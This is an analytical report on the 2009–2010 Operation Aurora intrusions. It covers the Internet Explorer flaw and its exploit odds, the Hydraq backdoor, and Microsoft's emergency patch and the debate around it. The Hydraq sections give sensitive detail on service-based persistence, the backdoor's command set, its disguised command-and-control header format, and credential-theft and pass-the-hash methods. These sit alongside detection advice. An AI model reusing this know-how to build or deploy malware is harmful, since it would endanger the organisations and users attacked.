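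That defence was weaker against an intruder already inside a company's network, which mattered for an attack like Aurora. Microsoft's *Additional information about DEP and the Internet Explorer 0day vulnerability* explained that Internet Explorer 8 blocked the .NET components on pages from the internet but allowed them on pages from a company's own network. Protected Mode was also off by default for internal pages. An intruder who controlled one office computer could in principle have put a malicious page on an internal server and attacked colleagues who had newer browsers. There is no report that the Aurora intruders did this, and they had easier ways to spread.

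Outside specialists took less than a week to extend the finished exploit to browsers on which the attackers' version did not work. The attackers had possessed the exploit since at least mid-December. They may have lacked people with the skill to extend it, or they may have seen no reason to do the extra work while enough of their targets ran Internet Explorer 6. The code would look the same either way, so its narrow reach is weak evidence of the limits of the attackers' abilities.

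### How much ASLR would have cost an attacker

Microsoft's figure of 1% for Internet Explorer 8 on Vista and Windows 7 reflects the small number of places where these systems could load a library, 256 according to the bulletin. An attacker who writes a fixed address into an exploit is therefore right once in 256 attempts, or about 0.4% of the time.

Microsoft's estimate for this exploit was nearly three times as high. The company first printed the formula 1/256 + 1/255 + 1/254, which comes to almost 1.2%, but described the result as less than 1%. Szabo (2010), of the University of Sydney's mathematics school, preserved the formula in *Microsoft arithmetic* and made fun of the error. Microsoft corrected the text to 1%, then removed the formula and gave the chance as approximately 1.1%, saying the exact calculation would be difficult to explain.

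If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.011, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.989^n.

This passes one half at n = 63, so an attacker would need 63 attempts for an even chance of getting in, and nearly all of them would crash somebody's browser. A 90% chance would take 209 attempts.

The attempts are independent only if they hit different computers, or the same computer after a restart. Whitehouse (2007), in *An Analysis of Address Space Layout Randomization on Windows Vista*, restarted a test machine thousands of times and recorded where its code loaded. Vista normally chose the libraries' position once per restart and used it for every program. An attacker who repeated the same wrong guess on the same computer would therefore keep failing until someone restarted it. An attacker who tried a new position each time would need 128 attempts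 for an even chance of success, instead of the 178 the formula gives, because each crash would rule out one position.

None of these odds suit an attacker who sends a handful of messages to chosen employees. One crash after clicking a link might go unreported, but dozens would be hard to miss, and each would give the company a chance to examine the page. Seltzer (2010), in *Re*, a message to a security mailing list, also argued that an attack that crashes the system 255 times out of 256 is not worth making. Even a successful attempt would leave the attacker confined to the sandbox.

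However, the 1.1% applies to one exploit with small changes, and a better exploit could avoid guessing. At a hacking contest in 2010, a researcher named Vreugdenhil broke into Internet Explorer 8 on Windows 7 through a different flaw, which he had picked because it let him get around ASLR. Dark Reading's *Hacker Cracks Internet Explorer 8 On Windows 7* reports that he took about two weeks to write an exploit that beat both ASLR and DEP. A patient group could therefore have attacked a newer computer with a more suitable flaw and some weeks of an expert's time.

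In a mailing-list post, *Dep and aslr and /gs and so on*, Aitel (2009) estimated that the new protections together raised attackers' costs by one or two orders of magnitude, but dismissed this as "just inflation". The post offered no data to support the estimate. Microsoft's *On the effectiveness of DEP and ASLR* likewise states that DEP and ASLR make exploits more costly to develop and that attackers can sometimes bypass both.

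### The work behind the exploit

The flaw was the scarce part of the attack. It had gone unreported for almost a decade in one of the world's most widely used programs, but finding it did not require a government's resources. A short script can trigger the bug, usually crashing the browser, and bug hunters look for such crashes. They often use fuzzing tools, which feed a program large amounts of random input and record what breaks it. At least one other person found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft months before Google noticed the intrusion.

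Chappell wondered whether the attackers had discovered the flaw by chance around the same time or had known about it for years. They could also have bought it.

Turning the flaw into an exploit for Internet Explorer 6 was routine by comparison. The heap spray technique was at least four years old, the exploit refilled freed memory by brute force, and the attackers may have taken the short program from older code. One competent specialist could probably have written the exploit in a few days to a few weeks. This rough estimate is based on the pace of the outside researchers, who started from a working example, and on Vreugdenhil's two weeks on a much harder target.

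Old software made the attack easier. On Internet Explorer 6 under Windows XP, the attackers did not have to bypass DEP, guess at addresses or escape from a sandbox. Chappell found it strange that anyone would attack Google this way, since Google made its own browser and he expected few of its staff to use any version of Internet Explorer, let alone an old one. The attackers may have known which browser their targets used. A browser normally reports its version to every site it visits, so one harmless link would have been enough to find out. Or they may have sent the exploit without knowing and accepted that it would fail on some machines.

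Old browsers remained in use for many years after the attack. On 20 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US government's cybersecurity agency, added CVE-2010-0249 to its catalogue of known exploited flaws and gave federal agencies two weeks to fix it or stop using the product. Four of the other six flaws it added that day also dated from 2008 to 2010. The notice cites evidence of active exploitation but gives no details, so the entry may refer to the attacks of 2009 and 2010 rather than a new campaign.

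## What Hydraq did and how it reached its operators

The exploit let the attackers run code inside Internet Explorer, but that code would stop when the browser closed. To keep their access to the computer, they used that code to download and install the Hydraq backdoor.

### From a download to a Windows service

According to McAfee, the exploit downloaded an installer that set up the backdoor to load whenever the computer started. Hydraq's main file was a DLL, a library of code that runs only when another program loads it. Trend Micro's *TROJ_HYDRAQ* describes a sample in which this file was stored in the Windows system folder as Rasmon.dll, while Symantec found random file names.

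Windows has many services, programs that run in the background without a window. It keeps some of them in DLLs and uses a host program, svchost.exe, to load them. ThreatExpert's *Trojan.Hydraq Exposed* (2010) explains how Hydraq joined them:

1. It created an entry for a new service in the registry, the database where Windows keeps its settings. The service's name was RaS followed by four random characters.
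2. It set the service to start automatically and to run as LocalSystem, an account with almost unlimited rights on the machine.
3. It added the name to a list of services that svchost.exe loads together. It first checked that no name on the list began with RaS, so that it would not install itself twice.
4. It recorded the location of its DLL so that svchost.exe could find it.

From then on, Windows loaded the backdoor alongside its own services. In the list of running programs, it would have appeared only as svchost.exe, which every Windows computer runs in several copies. The attackers probably chose the letters RaS to resemble RasMan, the Windows service that manages dial-up and VPN connections.

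Windows loaded Hydraq on request, so Hydraq did not need to force its code into the memory of a running program, as some malware does to hide. But this method leaves a permanent entry in the registry, and an investigator who knows the naming pattern can search all of a company's computers for it. *Hydraq Attack's Resiliency Uncovered* (Hines, 2010) quotes Symantec's Patrick Fitzgerald, who called the technique effective but "neither new, nor complex". Conficker, a worm that had already spread widely, also used the technique.

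All four steps change parts of Windows that only an administrator can change. The exploit ran with the employee's rights, so this installation worked only if the employee used an administrator account, as many people did on Windows XP. Stamos advised companies to take administrator rights away from almost all employees. The exploit would still have worked, but the attackers would have needed a second exploit to install Hydraq as a service.

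### What the operators could do

ThreatExpert found 29 commands in Hydraq's code, which its programmers had numbered by group.

| Group | What the operators could order |
|---|---|
| 0 | Adjust the backdoor's privileges; end running programs |
| 1 | List services, check their status and control them |
| 2 | Receive a new program and run it |
| 3 | List, read, change, create and delete registry entries |
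| 4 | List drives; read, copy, rename and run files; change file attributes; delete folders |
| 5 | Shut down or restart the computer; clear the event logs; uninstall the backdoor |
| 6 | List the files in a folder |
| 7 | Load the component that showed the employee's screen |
| 9 | Read or delete one particular file in the system folder |

The command numbering has gaps. There is no group 8, and the only command in group 7 is number 11. The programmers may have removed functions or reserved numbers for functions they never wrote, and either explanation would fit a program that had gone through several versions.

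Most of these commands perform ordinary system administration, and a company's own support staff use similar tools, but two are more revealing. One let an operator clear the logs where Windows records logins and errors, which would deprive an investigator of evidence unless the company kept copies elsewhere. The other let the operator send any program to the computer. Hydraq saved the program in the temporary files folder as mdm.exe, the name of a Microsoft debugging tool, and ran it.

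That second command let the attackers keep the backdoor simple, because they could add whatever they needed for a particular victim. None of the 29 commands steals a password or infects another computer. MITRE's *Hydraq* (2018), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' methods, lists 19 techniques for the backdoor, and none of them covers either task. The operators therefore needed other tools to spread through a company.

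Symantec considered Hydraq "very much a standard backdoor" and less sophisticated than the rest of the attack. It had no defenses against debuggers, which analysts use to run a program one instruction at a time. Its programmers had only split some of the code into fragments that it jumped back and forth between, which slows down anyone reading the code but does not hide anything.

### A live view of the screen

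Two more files, acelpvc.dll and VedioDriver.dll, let the operators watch the employee's screen. The attackers had based this component on VNC, a free, open-source program for controlling a computer remotely. When an operator gave the command, Hydraq loaded acelpvc.dll if it was present, and the component streamed the desktop live to a remote computer.

A live view of an employee's screen shows an intruder things that are hard to learn from files, such as which internal websites the employee uses and how colleagues write to each other. Somebody has to watch while the employee is working, so an attacker with hundreds of infected computers could watch only a few of them. The method therefore suited an operation with a small number of chosen victims.

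The component may be older than the rest of Hydraq. Symantec dated the two files to 2006 and other parts to 2009, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *More details emerge on Hydraq trojan*. In *Operation Aurora: Clues in the Code*, Joe Stewart of SecureWorks also reported finding modules from May 2006 but no sample of the main backdoor from before 2009, and concluded that development had been under way for quite some time.

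The compiler, the tool that turns source code into a program, took these dates from the clock on the programmer's computer. Symantec warned that the clock might have been wrong. Even if it was right, the dates do not show how much work the attackers did. They could have spent three years improving Hydraq, or they could have added an old screen viewer to a backdoor they wrote in 2009.

Stewart also traced a piece of borrowed code in Hydraq, a routine that computes a checksum, which is a short number used to detect whether data changed in transit. Such routines usually use a table of 256 constants, but Hydraq's has only 16. The shorter table saves memory on very small devices but has little benefit on an office computer.

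Stewart found matching source code in a Chinese-language paper about microcontrollers, the simple chips inside appliances, and took this as evidence that the author read Chinese. But he had searched the web for the name of a variable in that code, so he would have missed code that used the same method with a different variable name. The routine is better evidence of how the programmer worked. The programmer had copied it without adapting it to Windows, so in Hydraq it produced a 32-bit number instead of the intended 16-bit one. The result matched neither common standard, but this caused no problem as long as the attackers' server used the same routine.

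### The connection to the server

Hydraq's code contained the names of its servers. To reach one, the backdoor looked up the server's numerical address in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory. It then connected to that address, sent an opening message and details of the infected machine, and waited for commands. The details included the computer's name, Windows version, processor and memory size, which would have helped the operators tell their victims apart.

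The infected computer always started the connection to Hydraq's operators. Company firewalls block most connections that outsiders start but let employees' computers reach the web, so they were unlikely to block Hydraq's connections.

Symantec listed seven server names, although McAfee later dropped all but one from its own definition of the attack, according to Threatpost's *Remember Aurora–and Other Botnets*. One of the seven imitated Yahoo with an extra "o", and others began with harmless words such as "update" and "blog". Most belonged to dynamic DNS services, where anyone could register a name for free. If investigators blocked one address, the attackers could move to another machine and Hydraq would find it under the same name. Stamos saw the attackers use dynamic DNS this way to stay ahead of investigators.

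Hydraq connected on port 443. A port number tells the receiving computer which kind of service a connection is for, and 443 normally means HTTPS, which is encrypted web traffic. It was a common choice. In Netresec's *How to detect reverse_https backdoors*, Erik Hjelmvik cites Mandiant's finding that 83% of the backdoors used by groups like the one behind Hydraq connected out on port 443 or on port 80, which is for unencrypted web traffic.

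Many companies inspected traffic on port 80 with a *web proxy*, a machine that fetches pages for employees and can block suspicious ones. They usually did not inspect traffic on port 443, because SSL, the encryption HTTPS used at the time, hid the content from everyone between the browser and the website.

The Hydraq backdoor sent data in its own format instead of SSL, but over the port normally used for SSL. This was enough to get past a firewall that checked only port numbers. Any device that checked the content would have detected the difference, because a genuine SSL connection begins with a recognisable unencrypted exchange.

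### How Hydraq disguised its data

Each message began with a 20-byte header, followed by optional data. A byte is eight binary digits, and programmers usually write it as two hexadecimal digits after the prefix 0x.

Hydraq disguised the header differently in each direction. The infected computer, or client, inverted every bit, so that each 0 became a 1 and each 1 a 0. The server combined every byte with the constant 0xCC using XOR, an operation that flips a bit wherever the constant has a 1 and leaves it alone wherever the constant has a 0. A byte with the value 0x05 changes as follows:

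- From client to server: 0000 0101 becomes 1111 1010, which is 0xFA.
- From server to client: 0000 0101 XOR 1100 1100 gives 1100 1001, which is 0xC9.

The receiver repeats the operation to recover the original. Inverting 0xFA gives 0x05 again, and so does combining 0xC9 with 0xCC.

The first message from an infected computer was always the same. Threatpost's *Inside The Aurora (Google Attack) Malware* reproduces it from an analysis by McAfee's Guilherme Venere, and Symantec published the layout of the header. Together, the two make it possible to decode the message:

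| Position | Field | As sent | Decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bytes 1–4 | Major code | FF FF FF FF | 00 00 00 00 |
| Bytes 5–8 | Minor code | FF FF 00 00 | 00 00 FF FF |
| Bytes 9–12 | Sub-code | FE FF FF FF | 01 00 00 00 |
| Bytes 13–16 | Size of the optional data | FF FF FF FF | 00 00 00 00 |
| Bytes 17–18 | Checksum of the optional data | FF FF | 00 00 |
| Byte 19 | Key for the optional data | 88 | 77 |
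| Byte 20 | Padding | FF | 00 |

The size field decodes to zero, as it should for a message with only a header. In later messages, the major and minor codes probably carried the group and number of a command.

The client compressed any optional data, then combined each byte with a one-byte key it chose at random. The server could also disguise its data with such a key, but it did not compress the data or add a checksum. The header contained the key in both directions, so anyone who could decode the header also had the key.

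This disguised the traffic well enough to pass a casual inspection. A technician who searched it for file names or words such as "password" would find nothing, and a program that sorted connections by port would count them as web browsing.

The disguise on Hydraq's traffic was too weak to stop an analyst. The constants never changed, and most numbers in a header are small, so many of its bytes are zero. Those zeros appear as runs of FF in one direction and CC in the other, a pattern that proper encryption would not produce. An analyst with a copy of the backdoor could also read the method from its code. A company that had recorded the traffic could then decode past sessions and learn what the operators had ordered and taken.

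Security specialists differed sharply in how they described this channel. McAfee called it an encrypted covert channel that "masqueraded as an SSL connection", and Zetter (2010), in *Google Hack Attack Was Ultra Sophisticated, New Details Show*, reported the company's view that the attackers' mix of encryption, stealth and an unknown browser flaw was unprecedented. The researcher Marc Maiffret replied on a mailing list that McAfee presumably meant port 443 with "some simple XOR'd bytes". Maiffret's description gives a better idea of the work involved, which a programmer could do in an afternoon, though McAfee's word is defensible because MITRE classifies inversion and XOR as encryption.

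The fixed first message was a bigger mistake than the weak disguise, because defenders could search for it without decoding anything. On 24 February 2010, US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, published a rule that made network monitors raise an alarm when they detected these exact 20 bytes. Its *Malicious Activity Associated with "Aurora" Internet Explorer Exploit* (2010) also advised companies to search records of past traffic, but warned that US-CERT had not tested the rule.

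For this reason, Hjelmvik called the protocol poorly designed. A backdoor that used real SSL would have been harder to find, because defenders would have had to intercept the connection to read it. Free SSL software was available in 2009, so the attackers could have used it at little cost. By July 2011 Metasploit, a free toolkit for testing a company's security, could generate a backdoor that used real SSL. Hjelmvik tried it and still found signs of the backdoor in the part of the exchange that SSL leaves readable. The server's certificate, which is supposed to prove a website's identity, contained random names, was valid for exactly one month and had no trusted signature.

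### How providers cut the connection

Within about a week of Google's announcement, none of the seven servers could be reached. Symantec reported that the dynamic DNS services had pointed the attackers' domain names at 127.0.0.2, and that a hosting company had shut down the control server.

Every IP address that begins with 127 refers to the computer that uses it. When an infected machine looked up its server's name, it received one of these addresses, so it tried to connect to itself and no longer received the attackers' commands. Hydraq was still installed, but Symantec considered the remaining copies "effectively neutralised".

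The attackers had prepared for defenders to block addresses, but not for the loss of their domain names. Hydraq had no fallback like that of the earlier Conficker worm, which generated a new list of names every day, too many for defenders to seize easily. While a server was still working, the operators could have sent each infected computer a new version of Hydraq with different names. Once the old names were gone, they could no longer reach a computer through Hydraq alone.

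This weakness may have mattered less to an intruder who needed a few months inside a company than to a criminal who wanted to keep control of millions of home computers. Fixed names on free services cost little and worked until the victims noticed. By then the attackers had already taken source code from Google, and at other companies they had often set up a second way in.

### How companies found the infected computers

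The same dependence on names helped companies find infections. A backdoor has to look up its server's name before it can connect, and the company's own DNS servers normally handle the request. If those servers keep a log, an investigator who learns the name from one infected computer can list every other computer that has looked it up. This works even if the backdoor's data can't be decrypted, and it works after a takedown because the backdoor keeps looking up the name.

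Stamos called monitoring internal DNS queries the most effective way to track these attacks. He recommended logging both the queries and the answers, checking every query for a dynamic DNS name, and investigating machines that made such queries repeatedly. The answers matter because they record where the attackers' server was on a given day, even if it has since moved.

Google relied on the same method. Heather Adkins said in her conference talk that her team analysed large amounts of DNS data to find infected computers and work out how far the attack had spread. Clusters of queries showed where the intruders had been exploring the network. Another warning sign was traffic to a recently registered site that nobody at the company had visited before. Adkins thought DNS logs might be the only way to find new generations of malware.

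A security product that Adkins would not name, rather than DNS logs, first alerted Google. The team then computed a digital fingerprint of the malware and found that nobody else seemed to recognise it, which was the first clue that the infection was unusual. Adkins said the team benefited most from examining the computers, their event logs and the malware. She also said the alert made the team so sensitive that it had to avoid over-analysing every anomaly.

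Two other kinds of records helped iSEC's clients:

- **Central logs.** The companies that responded best had already collected their logs in one place, where they could follow an intruder from machine to machine. Scattered logs seriously hampered investigations. A central copy also survives if an operator uses Hydraq's command to clear the logs on an infected computer.
- **Web proxies.** Companies that sent all web traffic through a proxy could block the backdoor's connections and search the proxy's records for infected machines. Stamos advised the most security-conscious companies to have the proxy decrypt SSL too, which requires installing the company's own certificate on every computer so that browsers accept it.

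A proxy that insisted on genuine SSL would probably have stopped Hydraq altogether, because its traffic on port 443 was not SSL.

Antivirus software was much less useful, and failed at all of iSEC's clients. Stamos explained that these products mostly matched files against rules, and that an attacker who adapts malware to a particular product can easily avoid most of its other checks. Stewart said the software failed because the attackers had written their own code and used it against few targets. In Titan Rain, an earlier series of Chinese intrusions, the attackers had largely used common backdoors that antivirus companies already knew.

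An antivirus vendor can write a detection rule only after it has a sample, and quiet, targeted attacks give it little chance of getting one. McAfee had partial coverage of the files on 14 January and released the rest the next day, at least a month after the attackers broke into Google. The attackers' code did not have to be brilliant to avoid detection, as long as no antivirus company had seen it.

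### From one computer to the company's network

Hydraq gave the attackers control of one employee's computer. To get further into the network, they needed passwords, above all that of a domain administrator, who can log in to any Windows machine in the company.

The software Stamos describes waited for an administrator to log in, then captured a hash, the scrambled form in which Windows handles a password. Sometimes the attackers did not have to wait for a person, because many companies had automatic tools that logged in to every computer with an administrator's account to check for missing patches. An attacker could often make such a tool fall back on NTLM, an old and weak login method, then recover the password by testing guesses.

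NTLM turns the same password into the same hash at every company, so attackers can compute the hashes of millions of likely passwords once and use the resulting table to look up hashes stolen from any victim. The cracking happens on the attackers' own machines, so the victim cannot see it or lock the account in response.

In some cases the attackers could skip cracking the password, because Windows accepts the hash itself for some logins. Many IT departments set up all their computers from one master copy, with the same local administrator password on each, so a hash from one computer could be used to log in to the others. Adkins mentioned this technique, called pass-the-hash, among the methods open to such attackers, along with reading saved passwords and recording keystrokes.

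With an administrator's password, the attackers could copy the company's password directory. Route Fifty's *Google attacks began with an employee's click, reports say* (2010) quotes George Kurtz of McAfee as saying that an intruder who has this directory can take over a network "in minutes". This is consistent with Stamos's account of the attackers' patience, since they may wait weeks for the right login but face few obstacles after getting it.

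The attackers then preferred to enter through the company's VPN rather than always rely on Hydraq. An intruder on the VPN makes no suspicious DNS requests, and the takedown of Hydraq's servers did not affect this route. Stamos advised companies to check their VPN for unexpected users and look for new accounts in unusual groups, such as backup administrators.

At Google, the intruders used the first employee's credentials to reach other servers, and installed a backdoor on each one once they had full rights. According to the Deccan Herald's version of John Markoff's article, they sent the stolen source code to computers at Rackspace, a Texas hosting company that didn't know about the transfer. Investigators did not know where the code went from there. Sending the files to a large American host first would have looked less suspicious than sending them straight to China.

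### What this part of the attack demanded

One or two competent Windows programmers could have written Hydraq itself. Most of its 29 commands call functions that Windows already provides, the attackers based the screen viewer on free software, and at least one routine came from a published paper. A rough estimate for a first version is a few weeks to three months of work. The dates from 2006 mean that development could have taken longer, but none of the program's functions would have required it. Adkins, who had good reason to make the intruders look formidable, said the malware was not particularly sophisticated.

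The infrastructure was also cheap. Dynamic DNS names were free, and renting a few servers would have cost at most a few hundred dollars a month.

The attackers wrote their own backdoor, Hydraq, instead of downloading a common one. This was probably their most worthwhile effort in the operation, because it kept antivirus software from recognising their files. Later campaigns also used variants of Hydraq, so the work of writing it was useful beyond this operation.

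The work inside each company's network added to the effort each victim required. Someone had to study the victim's systems, wait for an administrator, crack passwords and find the source code. This took people who knew how companies run Windows networks, as many system administrators do, and who had the discipline to stay unnoticed for weeks.

Hydraq's operators and programmers may have been different people. Help Net Security's *Operation Aurora malware investigated* reports that the security firm HBGary found the control system seemed designed for Chinese users. If the programmers built it for others to use, the group could have added operators without hiring more programmers. The number of companies it could attack at once would then have depended mainly on how many operators it had.

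## Microsoft's emergency patch and the months before it

The break-ins depended on a browser flaw that Meron Sellem, a researcher at the Israeli security firm BugSec, had privately reported to Microsoft in August 2009. Microsoft was preparing a fix when the attackers used the flaw against Google.

### The sequence of events

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 August 2009 | BugSec reports the flaw to Microsoft |
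| Early September 2009 | Microsoft confirms it and later plans a fix for February |
| Mid-December 2009 | Google detects the intrusion |
| 11 January 2010 | Microsoft learns of the attacks |
| 14 January 2010 | Microsoft publishes a security advisory with interim advice |
| 15 January 2010 | Exploit code becomes public |
| 19 January 2010 | Microsoft announces that it will release the patch early |
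| 21 January 2010 | Microsoft releases the patch in bulletin MS10-002 |
| 9 February 2010 | Original release date |

The August date comes from BugSec's bulletin, which The Register cites in *MS knew of Aurora exploit four months before Google attacks*. On the day of the patch, Bryant, who handled security communications at Microsoft, said the company heard of the attacks on 11 January and found, while investigating them, that the flaw was the one it had confirmed in September.

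Microsoft normally releases patches on the second Tuesday of each month. The January batch came out on 12 January, the day after Microsoft learned of the attacks, so the next regular date was 9 February. A patch released outside this schedule is called an *out-of-band update*.

About four weeks passed between Google's discovery of the intrusion and the notice to Microsoft. The investigators may have needed that time to trace the infection from an alarm inside the network back to the first click and the browser flaw.

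GCVE's *CVE-2010-0249* (2010), a copy of the flaw's entry in the public register, lists 7 January as the date the flaw's number was reserved, four days before Microsoft says it heard of the attacks. Five other flaws in the same patch have the numbers immediately before it, from CVE-2010-0244 to CVE-2010-0248. The early date is probably because Microsoft had set aside a block of numbers for its February release, which supports its account that a fix was already under way.

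### Who was exposed, and for how long

Microsoft released the patch 148 days after BugSec reported the flaw. Internet Explorer 6, 7 and 8 were vulnerable throughout that time. For the first 138 days, however, the known danger was limited to the few version 6 users the attackers had chosen.

Microsoft released the patch 10 days after the notice of the attacks. For the first three of those days, it knew that attackers were using the flaw but had not yet told its customers. Employees of companies that interested the attackers were still most at risk, including those at companies that had not yet found the intruders.

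The exploit was publicly available from 15 January. For the six days until the patch, criminals with no interest in source code could use it against ordinary people running version 6, without having to find the flaw themselves. Many more people were now at risk, but Microsoft observed a much smaller rise in attacks. On 18 January Bryant still described attacks on a very limited number of corporations. Three days later, Microsoft's *Out-of-Band Security Bulletin Webcast Q&A* (2010) reported a "limited increase" in use of the exploit and an "escalating threat landscape". If Microsoft had kept to its February date, the public code would have worked against fully patched computers for 25 days instead of six.

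Each computer remained vulnerable until the patch was installed. Home users with automatic updates received it without doing anything, while many companies tested patches before distributing them.

### What the patch contained

MS10-002 fixed eight flaws. Seven could let a web page run an attacker's code, and the eighth could leak information by bypassing a filter in Internet Explorer 8. A blog post of the same day, *MS10-002* (2010), listed nine because it counted credits, and Microsoft had credited two separate finders for one flaw.

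Software makers often take months over such fixes, and The Register attributes much of that time to testing. Internet Explorer was a particularly awkward case:

- **Many versions.** In the bulletin Microsoft lists 29 affected combinations of browser and Windows edition, from Internet Explorer 5.01 on Windows 2000 to version 8 on Windows 7.
- **Other programs.** The faulty page-drawing library also displayed pages inside other applications, so a mistake in the fix could break software that did not look like a browser.
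- **Add-ons.** Microsoft had to check that the patched browser still worked with Java, Adobe's add-ons and the small programs called ActiveX controls that many websites used.
- **Earlier fixes.** Each Internet Explorer patch included all the previous ones, so customers could not take the urgent repair alone.

One customer said during the webcast that, after the update, Internet Explorer 7 crashed on virtual machines (computers imitated in software) and the email program Outlook 2003 would not start on them. Microsoft replied that it had tested the patch in virtual environments and referred the customer to its support staff.

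The early release also made extra work for administrators. The patch required a restart, and another customer complained of having to restart servers again just after installing January's regular patches. Qualys' *IE 0-day Patched Out-Of-band* (2010) raised the same concern but recommended installing the patch as soon as possible, because exploits were available and researchers had got around DEP.

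According to Qualys, a security company, the fix was essentially ready and tested when the attacks became public. That may slightly overstate how ready it was, since Bryant wrote on 18 January that Microsoft would release the fix once it had done enough testing. Microsoft needed the ten days only to finish a repair that was already months old, and fixing a flaw that nobody had reported would have taken longer.

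### What users could do in the meantime

Microsoft's main advice was to raise the browser's security setting to "High", which blocked scripts on web pages. This stopped the exploit, which needed a script to run, but it also stopped many ordinary websites from working. Microsoft warned that shops and banks used scripts for menus, order forms and account statements. Users could instead have the browser ask before running each script, but they would then get frequent prompts and have to judge whether each site was safe.

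Users could also keep a list of trusted sites on which scripts still ran. Microsoft suggested adding its own update sites, because installing the patch through them required an ActiveX control that the recommended settings could otherwise block.

Turning on DEP was less disruptive, though it could crash some add-ons. On 20 January Microsoft (2010) updated its advisory to suggest disabling ActiveX controls in Office 2007 as another workaround. The CERT Coordination Center explained that an attacker could also reach the flaw through an Office document. With the controls disabled, documents that relied on them would not work properly.

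### The German and French warnings

The German and French governments gave simpler advice. On 15 January, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) recommended against using Internet Explorer 6, 7 or 8, as DW's *Cyber threat* (2010) reported. CERTA, a French government agency that responds to computer attacks, then gave the same advice. Digital Health's *France and Germany issue IE warning* (2010) quotes CERTA's recommendation to use another browser until Microsoft released a patch.

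The BSI expected attackers to exploit the flaw widely within a short time. The agency wrote that Protected Mode and disabling scripts made an attack harder but could not completely prevent it, according to the English text reproduced in Graham Cluley's *German Government*. Microsoft had the better technical case on scripts, since the exploit depended on a script.

Microsoft disagreed with the governments about the risk. Cliff Evans, its head of security and privacy, told BBC News that the company had seen only code aimed at Internet Explorer 6. He called the risk "minimal" and Internet Explorer 8 the "most secure browser on the market", according to a repost of the BBC's report, *Germany and France combined warning against Internet Explorer* (2010). TechRadar's *German government warns citizens off IE* reported that Thomas Baumgaertner, Microsoft's spokesman in Germany, also said the risk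 to users was low.

Evans was right about the attacks so far, but they were a poor guide to the following week because anyone could now download the code and adapt it. Outside specialists soon did so for Internet Explorer 7 and 8. The governments' advice looks sensible for households, which could install Firefox or Chrome in minutes for free.

Upgrading or switching browsers was harder for companies. One webcast participant had machines whose software ran only with Internet Explorer 6, so they could not move to version 8 or easily switch browsers. Digital Health reported that people thought the threat was higher in the public sector, where older versions were more common. Bryant noted that other applications that used the page-drawing library and allowed scripts could also be attacked, so switching browsers did not remove all the risk.

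CERTA may have known more than it said in its short warning. Microsoft thanked CERTA in the bulletin, along with Google, Mandiant, Adobe and McAfee, for details of targeted attacks on Internet Explorer 6 users. This could mean that the attackers had a target in France, or that another group had started using the exploit.

### Was it a zero-day?

The answer depends on the definition, and on the date.

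| Meaning of "zero-day" | When the flaw stopped being one | Did the December attacks use one? |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor does not know of the flaw | 26 August 2009 | No |
| There is no patch and no published way to reduce the risk | 14 January 2010 | Yes |
| There is no patch | 21 January 2010 | Yes |

Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, use the broadest of these meanings, a flaw with no publicly released patch. They explain that the name refers to the number of days the vendor has known of the flaw. Microsoft had known of this one for about 111 days by mid-December, so it fits their definition but not their explanation of the name.

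OSVDB, a public database of software flaws, raised the strictest objection to the term "zero-day". On its blog, it criticised the magazine Wired for reporting that Microsoft had learned of the "zero-day" months earlier, and asked whether a flaw still counted as one if someone had reported it to the vendor before any attack. Microsoft itself used "0day" in the title of a blog post on 18 January and filed its first announcement under the tag *Zero-Day Exploit*. When a customer asked in the webcast whether this was a "zero-day" or an emergency patch, the staff avoided both terms and called it an out-of-band update.

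"Zero-day" is a fair label for the flaw in December. For a company defending itself, whether a patch exists is a more useful test than whether Microsoft knew about the flaw, because without a patch, an employee's computer could have every available update and still be open to the attack.

### Whether Microsoft was slow

News that Microsoft had known of the flaw since the previous summer drew immediate criticism. The Register wrote that the company had "finally got around to" patching it. OSVDB's blog replied that the critics had singled out one flaw because it became famous, and listed how long the others in the same bulletin had waited. It had only an approximate September date for the Aurora flaw. With BugSec's date, the list looks like this:

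| Flaw | Reported to Microsoft | Days until the patch |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2010-0244 | 14 July 2009 | 191 |
| CVE-2010-0245 | 14 July 2009 | 191 |
| CVE-2010-0246 | 16 July 2009 | 189 |
| CVE-2010-0248 | 14 August 2009 | 160 |
| **CVE-2010-0249 (Aurora)** | **26 August 2009** | **148** |
| CVE-2010-0247 | 3 September 2009 | 140 |
| CVE-2010-0027 | 15 November 2009 | 67 |
| CVE-2009-4074 | 20 November 2009 | 62 |

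The median is 154 days, so Microsoft handled the Aurora flaw at about its usual speed. It took longer to patch four other flaws that let attackers run code (OSVDB, which used a later date, counted five). Nothing suggests that Microsoft neglected this report in particular, or that it knew of any attack before 11 January.

This defence is limited because it clears Microsoft of mishandling one report by showing that the company routinely left dangerous flaws open for five or six months. OSVDB made the same point and argued that journalists should have complained about all six code-execution flaws that Microsoft had known about since September or earlier.

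A somewhat faster patch might not have protected Google. The last regular release before Google noticed the intrusion was on 8 December, 104 days after BugSec's report, and Microsoft fixed only two of the eight flaws that quickly. A patch that day would have given companies only about a week to install it, and the attackers may already have broken in. A patch in October or November would have given the victims a better chance, provided that the attackers had no other flaw to use, though they might well have had one. Ablon and Bogart suggest that different parties may seldom hold the same flaw because software contains so many. If so, a determined attacker would still have others to find after one was fixed.

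### Whether the attackers found the flaw themselves

Someone at BugSec found and reported the flaw, and the attackers had it within four months. They could have discovered it independently, bought it from someone who had, or learned of it from a leak at BugSec or Microsoft. No investigator has published evidence of a leak. Microsoft gave 52 antivirus partners technical guidance on detecting the attack, but only on 20 January, too late to have helped the attackers.

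Research on how often two parties find the same flaw gives a rough idea of whether coincidence is plausible. Ablon and Bogart obtained data on more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group had collected between 2002 and 2016. They asked what share of the group's secret flaws other people would find and disclose in a given time, if the group threw out the publicly known ones at the end of each period:

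- within 90 days, a median of 0.87%;
- within a year, a median of 5.76%;
- over the whole 14 years, about 40%.

These figures vary a lot from period to period; the standard deviation of the yearly figure, 6.79 percentage points, is larger than the figure itself. The figures probably also understate how often people rediscover flaws, because the study could count only discoveries that became public. If a second attacker had found one of the group's flaws and kept quiet, the flaw would still have counted as secret. Earlier estimates that Ablon and Bogart cite mostly fall between 2% and 10%, though the researchers behind them measured overlap in different ways.

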